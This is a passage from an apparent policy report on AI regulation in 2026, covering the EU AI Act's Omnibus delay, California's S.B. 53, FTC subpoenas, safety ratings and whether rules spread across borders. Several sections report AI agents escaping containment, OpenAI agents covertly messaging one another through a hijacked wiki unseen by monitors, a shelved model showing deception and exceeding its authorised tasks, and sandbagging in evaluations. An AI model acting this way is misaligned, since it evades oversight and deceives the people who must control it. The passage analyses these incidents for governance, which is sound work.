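The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, so the EU kept early protection for the most powerful models and gave it up mainly for uses of AI.

The new ban is itself a pre-emptive rule. It covers systems designed to produce such images. It also covers general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The Omnibus also gives the AI Office more power over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and lets more companies process sensitive personal data when they need it to find and correct bias.

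The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) estimates savings of €5 billion by 2029 for the whole digital package, which covers data protection, cookies and the reporting of cyberattacks as well as AI. The Commission's staff document estimates savings from the AI part at €297 million to €433 million a year. Supporters often cite the €5 billion figure. The German AI Association's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which welcomes the changes as relief for start-ups, cites it even though the paper is about the AI proposal.

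Between half and three-quarters of this smaller sum, about €223 million, was to come from ending companies' duty to train staff. The Commission reached that figure by estimating that 222,750 firms used AI and would each save roughly €1,000. It had proposed moving the duty to governments, but legislators kept a softer version for companies, so firms will save less.

Most of the rest, €68 million to €204 million, is the cost of complying without standards, which the delay avoids. The Commission assumed that missing standards would raise costs by 34%, the average from its survey. That average appears to count the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as if they expected no increase. Without them, the average would be about 57% and the saving €113 million to €340 million. The Commission may therefore have overstated one part of the savings and understated this one. The saving from the delay ends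 when the standards arrive.

Consumer groups and some standards bodies urged the Commission not to slow the Act's implementation, because that might discourage companies from investing in compliance. Trade unions and other campaigners feared weaker protection. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research institute Funcas, argued that postponement would damage the EU's credibility as a rule-maker, and that Europe needed capital market reform to compete. In *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for a committee of the European Parliament, Skiotytė distinguished changes that merely cut paperwork from those that alter safeguards.

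Some of this criticism had an effect. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* records that the Parliament and the member states restored some duties in March 2026 and added the ban on intimate images. Under one restored duty, providers who decide that their system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still enter it in a public database, a requirement the Commission had wanted to drop. Negotiators reached a deal in May, and the European Parliament (2026) approved it on 16 June. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

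The Commission accepted that the delay would postpone benefits for fundamental rights and judged this proportionate, but it did not put a monetary value on the loss. If each wrongful rejection by biased software cost a job applicant €5,000, about 14,000 extra rejections a year would cancel out the Commission's lower estimate of the saving from postponement, but nobody knows whether the delay would cause that many.

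Some of the gaps in protection will also outlast the delay. A high-risk system on the market before the new date can generally stay on sale without meeting the requirements as long as its design does not change significantly. A company that launches software for ranking job applicants in November 2027 could keep selling the same version for years. The postponement gives companies 16 more months to launch such products.

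Even so, the case for some delay was reasonable. Companies cannot follow a standard that does not exist, and small firms, unlike large ones, cannot pay lawyers to guess what it will require. But the problem arose mostly because the EU set a deadline before the standards were ready. Legislators could avoid this by having each duty take effect only once companies have the tools they need to comply. With the dates now fixed, the same problem could recur if the standards are late again.

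### Sandboxes and staged permission

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product under official supervision before it meets every ordinary requirement. The AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes, and shields companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith from fines under the Act. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to open an EU-wide sandbox for some products, with priority for smaller firms, and makes it easier to test high-risk products in real conditions. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies three difficulties with these schemes: whether authorities have the capacity to run them, how authorities coordinate, and whether companies will want to join.

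British experience with financial technology suggests that sandboxes can help firms raise money. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020) that firms which entered the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards than firms that did not. The regulator chose the participants, so some might have done well anyway. Its endorsement may also impress investors whether or not the product is safe.

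Utah has gone further by letting an AI system prescribe medicine, with physician oversight reduced in stages. A 2024 state law allows officials to relax particular rules for a company during a trial. In a pilot that began in October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) in Becker's Hospital Review. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

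Here a pre-emptive rule makes adoption possible, because without the pilot the law would reserve these prescriptions for licensed clinicians. Patients get treated sooner, and the state learns how the system performs while a doctor can still catch its mistakes.

Such evidence can miss rare errors. If the system made a serious error once in every 100 prescriptions, there would be about a 63% chance of seeing at least one in the first 100 patients. If it erred once in 1,000, the chance would be only 10% after 100 patients and 39% after 500. Even with no errors in 500 patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.6%, which may be acceptable for acne cream but would not be for chemotherapy.

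Staged permission suits products whose failures are frequent enough to observe and mild enough to correct. It is much less reassuring for a frontier model, because a rare failure could do enormous damage the first time it happens. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos resembled staged permission, but a small trial with trusted partners could not have shown what criminals would do with the model.

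### Better measurements

The Omnibus has accidentally created a good opportunity for research by staggering the high-risk duties, which will start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for regulated products. Researchers could record investment, product launches and prices in both groups from now on and see whether the first group changes when its duties begin. They would have to watch for companies that rush out products before the deadline, which would inflate the number of launches in the weeks beforehand. Studies like that of Prabhakar and colleagues cannot replace this work because they score national policies as written and do not estimate their results.

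S.B. 53 is harder to study because five to eight companies are too few for statistical methods to reveal much. The companies' own records would be more useful. Developers could separate the staff hours they spend because of the law from those they would spend on safety anyway, and an auditor could check the division. They could also record when each model was technically ready, when they released it in each market, and what caused any delay. Companies now tend to blame regulation for late launches without giving evidence that others can test.

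The evidence that regulation reduces investment or delays releases would be much stronger if the same effect appeared under several laws, grew with the strictness of the duties and was absent among exempt firms. If exempt start-ups suffered as much as regulated ones, the cause would probably be something other than the regulation. To show that rules speed adoption by building trust, researchers would need to find that people or hospitals took up a product sooner because it had passed a required check. They could test this by telling only some buyers about the check. The Commission plans to evaluate the AI Act in 2029, only about a year after the last of the postponed duties begins, so it should start collecting this information well before then.

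## Whether the rules change what developers do

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to judge whether the new rules were working. California's S.B. 53 had been in force for a month, and the European Commission could not yet fine a model provider. Ten months later, developers clearly send regulators more documents than they did. There is much less evidence that they build, test or release models differently, and where they do, the law is only one possible reason.

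### The first information requests

The Commission moved quickly after gaining its powers on 2 August. Detailed rules on how it evaluates models and runs cases that may end in a fine took effect eight days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By 26 August, a spokesman had confirmed that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received one, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

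Accounts differ on who those companies were. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name them when she announced the requests to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that the requests went mainly to firms not already in informal contact with the AI Office. That would probably have left out OpenAI and Anthropic, and in mid-September the Commission had still not said whether either company had received a request. But on 9 October Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (Constantin, 2026).

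There were probably two rounds of requests, a broad one in August and a narrower one in October. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, to which the scientific panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), the Commission asked about every instance in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. Uuk says the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

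These questions are about developers' conduct. The August round included a question about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, and a company without such an environment has to admit it or risk a fine for a misleading answer. The October question about changes since the incidents is more useful, because honest replies would describe each company's practice before and after them. The Commission should publish as much of those replies as confidentiality allows.

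The Commission has also made threats. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model. By early December it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

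### A report with no date

One case shows how hard it is to tell whether a reporting duty works. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. OpenAI's monitoring missed this, but outside researchers found it. The company confirmed it on 5 September, weeks after its leaders had learned of it.

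OpenAI also filed an incident report with the Commission, but Regnier would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If the report arrived before the researchers published, the AI Act gave officials information they would otherwise have lacked, but after publication they could have read most of it in the press.

The Act requires a report "without undue delay", but the Code's firm deadlines may not have applied, because nobody has shown that the agents on the wiki stole anything or did measurable damage. OpenAI said the industry should already have agreed on standards for reporting such events, and promised its own disclosure framework.

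### Whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing

The Commission's possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic depend on whether the Act's research exemption covers the summer's incidents, a question no court has settled. The exemption applies to research, testing and development on a model before its release. Lawmakers wanted researchers to be free to experiment, and seem to have assumed that experiments would stay in the laboratory. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the exemption does cover the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questioned whether the Act applies to them.

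The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave the laboratory, so this exception probably does not help the Commission much, even though an agent that attacks a real company is acting in real-world conditions.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument because it requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from the model's development, release and use. On this reading, a company that sells such a model must consider what might go wrong while testing it. The Next Web reports that the Commission may make roughly this argument and treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

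The argument is strongest when the company already sells the escaped model. Suppose a developer switches off the safeguards on a model with millions of European users, tests its hacking skills and loses control of it. Because the model is on the market, Article 55 plainly applies to its provider, and the only dispute is whether the test counts as exempt research. If the same thing happens with a research model that the company never plans to release, it may not count as a general-purpose model under the Act. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face breach came from a research model of this kind.

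Another difficulty is that the main incidents happened before the Commission could enforce the duties. It would have a stronger case over a failure that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that a company had not corrected.

Virkkunen has said that the existing rules are perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* quotes Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, as saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Both may be right if the Commission wins its argument about Article 55 but takes years to do so. Until then, developers have some reason to do their riskiest work on models they never release. Legislators could remove that incentive by stating that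 the safety and reporting duties cover internal models above a certain level of capability.

### What S.B. 53 has produced

California's S.B. 53 has led developers to publish frameworks, as intended. Anthropic released one in December 2025, just before the law took effect, and said it would use this framework for legal compliance and keep its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it removed from the voluntary policy a 2023 promise not to train more powerful models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them. S.B. 53 did not prevent this because it binds a developer only to its statutory framework, which the developer can also change if it publishes its reasons.

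A company that may be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less, or to put its ambitious promises in a document that the law does not cover. There is no evidence that this was Anthropic's motive, but lawmakers should expect this response to any law that enforces commitments companies write themselves.

The first public allegation of a violation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the framework called for protection against misaligned behaviour in such models. OpenAI replied that this protection was necessary only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Fortune reported that the Attorney General's office would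 not say whether it was investigating.

A vague framework places few demands on developers and is hard to enforce. Regulators could reduce this problem by insisting on measurable terms. According to the November 2026 Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, two of the main choices California still has to make are how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

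The public cannot count those reports until the state publishes its first annual summary in 2027. The summary will probably omit the most newsworthy failures, because the law did not require developers to report any of the summer's escapes.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The strongest federal action so far has come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law and has no AI statute. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under a 1914 law. Any company that advertises a safeguard it does not use, including an AI developer, may be deceiving its customers.

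In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported that the FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

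The FTC's subpoenas are good evidence for people who think existing law is enough. The FTC obtained the power to question these companies without waiting for Congress, and a subpoena is harder to satisfy than a published framework. But it sent the subpoenas after the damage had occurred, and a deception case requires a misleading claim. A developer that says nothing about how it isolates its test environments has made no claim to investigate. Disclosure laws help because each published framework contains statements the FTC can compare with the company's records.

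### Outside ratings

Several outside groups grade developers. The best-known assessment is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules. A panel of experts grades each company on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of much more powerful AI.

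The three best-graded companies had all signed the EU's whole Code of Practice, while Meta had refused. This does not show that the Code caused the difference, because companies that already took more care had less to lose by signing, and the same three led the index in July 2025, before the duties applied. xAI got a D despite signing the safety chapter.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that followed companies' promises at the Seoul summit against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not stated numerically how much risk they would tolerate, or said which capabilities would make them pause development. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could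 improve considerably by adopting what others already do.

A low mark here means that the document is weak, though the company's practices may be better than it shows. In an earlier study of voluntary promises to the White House, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 of 16 companies zero for protecting their model weights, because the companies had published no evidence that they did. Some of them surely did protect their weights. Ratings of this kind reward disclosure, so a law that compels disclosure will raise them even if nothing else changes.

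These grades are still useful as a baseline because they all date from before S.B. 53 took effect and before the Commission could impose fines. If the same graders applied the same criteria in 2027 and found that the regulated companies had improved on what the laws require but not on other matters, that would be decent evidence that the laws had an effect.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

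OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Early rules are meant to produce decisions like this, but no regulator is known to have ordered this one.

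The law may nevertheless have played a part. The Code and S.B. 53 both require a developer to follow its own safety framework, so releasing GPT-6.1 Astra could have been illegal if the tests it failed belonged to that framework. Jain's phrase "company standards" could refer to the framework or to a separate internal standard, which neither law covers.

The timing suggests several sources of pressure. News of the decision came on 28 September, 17 days after Regnier spoke of recalling models and a little over three weeks after OpenAI admitted to the wiki incident. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another escape would have alarmed investors. Firms that give an agent access to their accounts do not want one that exceeds its instructions, so the model may simply have been a bad product.

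The decision also cost OpenAI fairly little, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and so lost only weeks of sales. If a company held back its best model for a year while a rival gained customers, that would be much stronger evidence that something other than commercial judgement influenced its decision.

OpenAI also shelved the release everywhere, whereas companies blocked only by European law usually launch elsewhere first, as Google and Apple have done. The AI Act is therefore unlikely to be the sole cause, but this is little evidence for or against the influence of S.B. 53, which applies in OpenAI's home state. Most plausibly, the summer's embarrassments led OpenAI to tighten its own standards, and the new laws made it riskier to ignore those standards. The company wrote in November that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Minutes of the meeting where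 it made the decision would show whether anyone mentioned the law, and the Commission could request them if they bear on compliance.

### What regulators need to check a claim

Until August 2026 the Commission could examine a frontier model only if the developer let it. When OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber earlier in the year, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that the Commission depended on such offers. The Commission can now demand access, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to Cornelißen.

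The kind of access testers get matters as much as their right to it. Through an API, a tester sees only the model's answers. If the model fails to write a working cyberattack, the tester cannot easily tell whether it lacks the ability or is deliberately underperforming. A tester who has the weights can retrain the model slightly on similar tasks and see whether the ability suddenly appears. METR warned that its early tests of OpenAI's o3 were "not robust to sandbagging", and that it had limited information about the model. The Future of Life Institute (2026) cited METR's warning when it urged the Commission to keep draft rules that would give evaluators the same levels of access as a provider's own employees.

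Using this access takes staff. In June 2026 the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had backed a plan for 200 staff, including 100 working on safety. The office has sent questions to more than 30 companies, while 40 people would be a reasonable number to supervise five. The scientific panel adds expertise, but its members have other jobs, and in late November they were still working out the scope of their first studies.

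Compute records offer a cheaper check, because they come partly from outside the developer. Suppose a company declares that it trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its cloud provider's invoices show that it rented 10,000 chips for 60 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they could have performed

10^4 × (4 × 10^14) × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

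The declared run accounts for less than 40% of that. The rest may have gone on failed experiments or on another model, and the company should be able to show which. An official needs only the invoices and the training logs to ask where it went. A developer that owns its data centres has no such invoices, so the regulator would need records of chip purchases and electricity use instead.

Incidents are much harder to verify. When the Commission asks for every breach of containment, a company can list only those it has found, and OpenAI's monitoring missed the wiki for two months. Spot checks would not help much. Anthropic's first search found six troubling runs among 141,006. An inspector who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. To check whether a company has reported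 everything, a regulator would have to search all the logs with its own software, and would first need a rule that makes the company keep them.

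## Whether rules spread across borders or are weakened by competition

A law that changes how a developer builds a model can protect people in countries that never passed it, because developers sell much the same models everywhere. But a government may weaken its law for fear of losing companies to a more permissive neighbour. The political scientist David Vogel described both patterns in *Trading Up* (1995). California's strict limits on car exhaust spread because manufacturers wanted to sell in its large market, and other states later adopted the same limits. Delaware is the usual example of competition weakening rules, since American states once competed for company registrations by offering managers easier rules.

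### What twenty middle powers have adopted

The August 2026 mapping by Schwab and colleagues is the most detailed evidence on how far rules for general-purpose AI have spread. It covers 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. France and Canada are included because outside estimates put the models of Mistral AI and Cohere below 10^26 FLOP.

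Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, official guidance, strategies and pending bills for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models and verifying claims about them, setting prohibitions and monitoring breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They used an AI model to find and translate many of the passages, checked them against the original texts, and asked outside experts to review the results. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents.

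Sixteen jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas (fifteen by the count in the paper's conclusion). But only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Schwab and colleagues describe governments as addressing the same subjects in similar words but differing on whether to make the provisions binding.

A complete incident-reporting duty specifies whom to tell, what triggers a report, the deadline and the consequence of not reporting. Singapore's framework recommends reporting incidents above a certain level of seriousness but does not define that level. Of the 27 reporting provisions in the sample, only three set both a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Two are in EU law, and the third covers the Brazilian courts' own use of AI.

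Counting documents can therefore give a misleading picture of how strictly a country regulates:

| Jurisdiction | Provisions found | Binding | Where the binding ones are |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44 | 12 | An online safety law and a criminal justice law |
| United Arab Emirates | 32 | 2 | Data protection rules of a financial zone in Dubai |
| Japan | 25 | 0 | None |
| India | 20 | 1 | Rules for online platforms |
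| South Korea | 16 | 8 | The AI Basic Act and its decree |

The study's sample includes 136 provisions on AI evaluation, but only six are binding, and 90 allow an organisation to test its own system. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The dangers that most worry frontier AI researchers also get little attention. Only one of the 127 prohibitions concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking, although the study excludes defence and national security law.

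Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. They contradict this in their section on evaluation, where they count Article 30 of South Korea's law as a binding duty that applies to the company that built the model. The conclusion is sound for the other 18 jurisdictions, but South Korea may be an exception.

The researchers chose the jurisdictions to cover a wide range, so the percentages do not describe the world as a whole. They also took their categories partly from EU law, which helps the EU score well. More importantly, they recorded what texts require, not what people do. A Japanese expert told them that companies there understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so Japan's zero probably understates the pressure on them. Data from one summer can show that two countries have similar rules, but not whether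 one copied the other or whether either is getting stricter.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's power to set rules for the rest of the world through the size of its market. People use the term loosely, but Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates adoption that the law requires from adoption for other reasons. An American company that follows the AI Act for a model it sells in Germany is obeying a law that applies to it. The rule has spread only if the company also follows it in Brazil, or if Brazil passes a similar law.

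Few legislatures have copied the AI Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, names Peru as the main imitator and reports that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 and Brazil's has not passed. Chile has a bill that closely follows the Act, but experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect it to go further in its present form. Elsewhere, governments have mostly borrowed the Act's idea of high-risk uses. None in the sample has adopted its category of general-purpose AI models by name.

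*Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for online shopping and social media. One reason may be the state of the EU's law. Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* treats the quality of regulation as a precondition for influence, and the EU had to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because the technical standards were late.

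A law can also influence other countries without being copied. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, compares two views of the AI Act, one as a global standard and the other as one approach among several, with governments learning from each other's results. On the second view, South Korea's decision to write its own threshold is a useful experiment. Almada and Radu, in *Brussels Side-Effect*, expected the Act to spread but warned that this would undermine the EU's ambition to export its values, because the Act is built on product safety law. A country could adopt the checks on products without the European courts and rights that surround them.

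### Measures that a company can confine to one market

The Brussels effect also depends on companies finding it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere than to treat each market differently. Firms often followed the EU's data protection law everywhere because they had rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data and had little reason to keep a second, weaker set. But Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph (2026) that an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents, giving European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else the legal minimum.

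Iradukunda (2025) argues that the EU's Code of Practice becomes the worldwide standard for companies that sign it, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a different model for each market would be too expensive. Christoph accepts that frontier models may be an exception, if the EU specifies its requirements early enough to affect how developers build them.

The disagreement comes down to a comparison of costs. Let m be what a company loses by applying a measure outside the strict market as well, and v the cost of keeping a separate version. If the strict market is worth serving, the company applies the measure everywhere when

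m < v

Suppose a law requires a model to refuse certain requests about software flaws. Refusing them worldwide would cost the developer $50 million in lost sales outside the law's jurisdiction, while training and testing a second model would cost $200 million, so the developer will sell the safer model everywhere. But if it can spend $2 million on a filter that blocks the requests only for users in that jurisdiction, only those users will get the protection.

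The answer therefore differs from one measure to the next:

| Safety measure | Can the developer confine it to one market? |
|---|---|
| Risk documents for a regulator | Easily, by sending them only where the law requires |
| Testing before release | Partly, by launching elsewhere first |
| Filters on requests and answers | Often, by switching them on by location |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Only by training another model |
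| Protecting the weights from theft | Hardly, because a copy stolen anywhere is just as useful to the thief |

Iradukunda is probably right about training data and security, and Christoph about paperwork. Testing falls somewhere in between. A developer can release a model in the United States before finishing the tests that the EU expects, but once it has the results, it knows about any danger the tests reveal, wherever the model is sold. Ignoring the results outside the EU would be embarrassing and might help victims sue.

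Governments that want their rules to protect people abroad should concentrate on how developers train and secure models, since rules about documents and filters are the easiest for developers to follow only in the countries that impose them.

### The same experts and companies

CSIS found four measures in all nine of the frameworks it compared, but doubts that the EU exported them. It attributes the overlap to "coevolution", in which the same people and companies worked on several sets of rules at once. Yoshua Bengio supported California's S.B. 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California Report and was vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency. Many of the same campaign groups, some funded by the same philanthropists, took part on both sides of the Atlantic, and the same few developers lobbied everywhere. The US also had some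 influence on the EU, whose AI Act negotiators used the compute threshold in Biden's 2023 order as a benchmark.

This explains the similarity between American and European rules better than the Brussels effect does. CSIS has a reason to play down European influence, since it wants Congress to build on the state laws and urges the government not to see them as EU imports. But the overlap in people is documented, and much of the wording in the state laws is American.

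Coevolution explains less about the rest of the world. CSIS acknowledges that voices from the Global South were missing. The Global Observatory (2024) describes a survey of more than 470 sets of AI rules and principles issued since 2011, of which 63% came from Europe, the United States and China and only 2% from Africa. Kenya and Nigeria have since drafted demanding bills, and their legislators may have had little choice but to start from texts others wrote.

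If CSIS is right, the agreement between the nine frameworks is also weaker evidence that the four measures work, because groups with overlapping members, advised by the same companies, could all make the same mistake.

### Whether competition weakened the rules

Until mid-2026, the strictest proposals usually failed or lost their strictest parts. Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, and no later state law has included its shutdown requirement. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models, but the final law has no such ban. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. According to Schwab and colleagues, the Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity, which the Commission could have used to extend the Code to companies that refused to sign.

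CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect" in the American states. Once California had settled on a mild law, New York's legislators and the sponsors of a Massachusetts bill moved quickly towards it. A rule can therefore weaken others as it spreads, because legislators find it easier to copy a law that has already survived industry opposition than to pass a stricter one.

The lock-in was only partial, though. New York set a shorter deadline for incident reports than California, and Illinois added annual audits. These later laws are stricter than California's, which suggests that states were not undercutting one another.

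Competition between jurisdictions probably did not cause most of the weakening either. Fear of competition played a part in California, Washington and Brussels, but Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 mostly for other reasons, and the EU's missing standards would have been a problem even without foreign rivals.

Moving to another country would not help an AI developer much, because it can escape the AI Act only by giving up European customers. A chemical company, by contrast, can escape a local pollution rule by building its factory abroad. Governments risk losing early access to new models, and perhaps some investment. A company can therefore credibly threaten to delay a launch, but a threat to leave a market of 450 million people for good is much less credible.

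### Reversal since summer 2026

Official proposals have changed direction. California may revive shutdown powers and compulsory independent testing, and Australia plans binding duties a year after dropping its earlier ones. According to Xinhua, the review that Australia's government accepted in full also recommended that it consider compulsory reports of misaligned behaviour. That would go beyond the harm-based definitions in the American state laws.

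The law has changed much less. Illinois legislators approved their audit requirement before the July incidents became public, and EU negotiators had agreed on their new ban on AI-generated intimate images in May. The Californian and Australian plans and the main federal bills are still proposals. Earlier bills lost their most demanding provisions between announcement and signature, so it is too soon to say this pattern has reversed.

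Industry opposition helped to weaken the earlier bills, but OpenAI now supports compulsory incident reporting in Australia, which is some reason to expect a different result this time. This is a small concession, because OpenAI already has to report incidents elsewhere. Developers' responses to shutdown orders and outside testing will be a better test of whether industry opposition has eased.

These plans are also poor evidence that rules spread by example, because several governments were reacting to the same escapes. Even the breach of its own website does not fully explain Australia's change. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes the country as already reversing its voluntary approach in July, two months before OpenAI told the government what had happened. However, the standards announced in July were mainly about data centres.

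### Leicht's case against using middle powers as a lever

Many safety campaigners hope that countries without a frontier developer can still influence how American companies build AI. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that this strategy was always somewhat flawed and is "now growing untenable". His main example is the AI Act, a "famously unpopular" law. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary of his work, its enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. He also argues that treaties cannot bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. The EU's earlier digital rules spread while few politicians elsewhere were paying attention, and AI now gets too much attention for that to happen again.

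Leicht thinks the strategy also harms the countries that follow it, because they suffer the disruption AI causes and receive few of the profits. He thinks they should focus on how their own people use AI. In an interview with Tom Reed, he said allied democracies should also build their own frontier models, at a cost of roughly $500 billion over four years.

His view of the constraints is widely shared. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, calls middle powers "structurally constrained" and says they favour soft law and international harmonisation. Schwab and colleagues respond mainly that most of these countries already do what he recommends, since the great majority of their provisions concern how people use, buy or distribute AI. Their response corrects his picture of middle powers but doesn't show that these countries could constrain a developer if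 they tried.

Events since August are a better argument against Leicht's view. The Omnibus delayed much of the AI Act but left the duties on frontier models in place, and OpenAI and Anthropic now have to answer the Commission's questions about how they contain their agents. OpenAI also apologized to Australia and promised to cooperate. These gains are modest and concern information more than the design of models. If the Commission fines an American developer and then backs down under pressure from the US government, that will support Leicht's view.

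Countries could gain more influence by acting together. *Middle powers in AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that they tie market access to common safety requirements. In the earlier example, a developer would leave a country where it earns $300 million a year in profit rather than spend $400 million a year on a safer version of its model. If ten such countries demanded the same version, leaving them all would cost $3 billion a year, so the developer would comply. This works only if the ten agree on identical requirements and none accepts a private deal. Even agreeing on which models to include would take work, because most jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' sample define the AI they cover in words, not by a number or list of models that others could match.

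Leicht's alternative would give the allies authority over at least one frontier developer, but it would not constrain American and Chinese developers. Adding a competitor might also make every developer hurry more. The plan would cost about $125 billion a year, far more than a common testing rule.

### Telling spread from coincidence

Researchers could measure the Brussels effect on companies directly by sending the same dangerous requests to a model from inside and outside the EU. If the model refused 95% in one place and 90% in the other, about 430 requests from each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Equal rates would suggest that the developer uses the same safeguards everywhere. To attribute this to the law, researchers would also need to know whether the safeguards improved when the law's duties began, and whether developers with no European customers made the same changes.

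Drafting records could show how laws spread. If a Kenyan or Australian bill repeats the Code's unusual phrases, its drafters probably used the Code. Sharing only general ideas more likely means that the drafters developed them independently or were reacting to the same incidents. Researchers could also ask officials which foreign laws they consulted.

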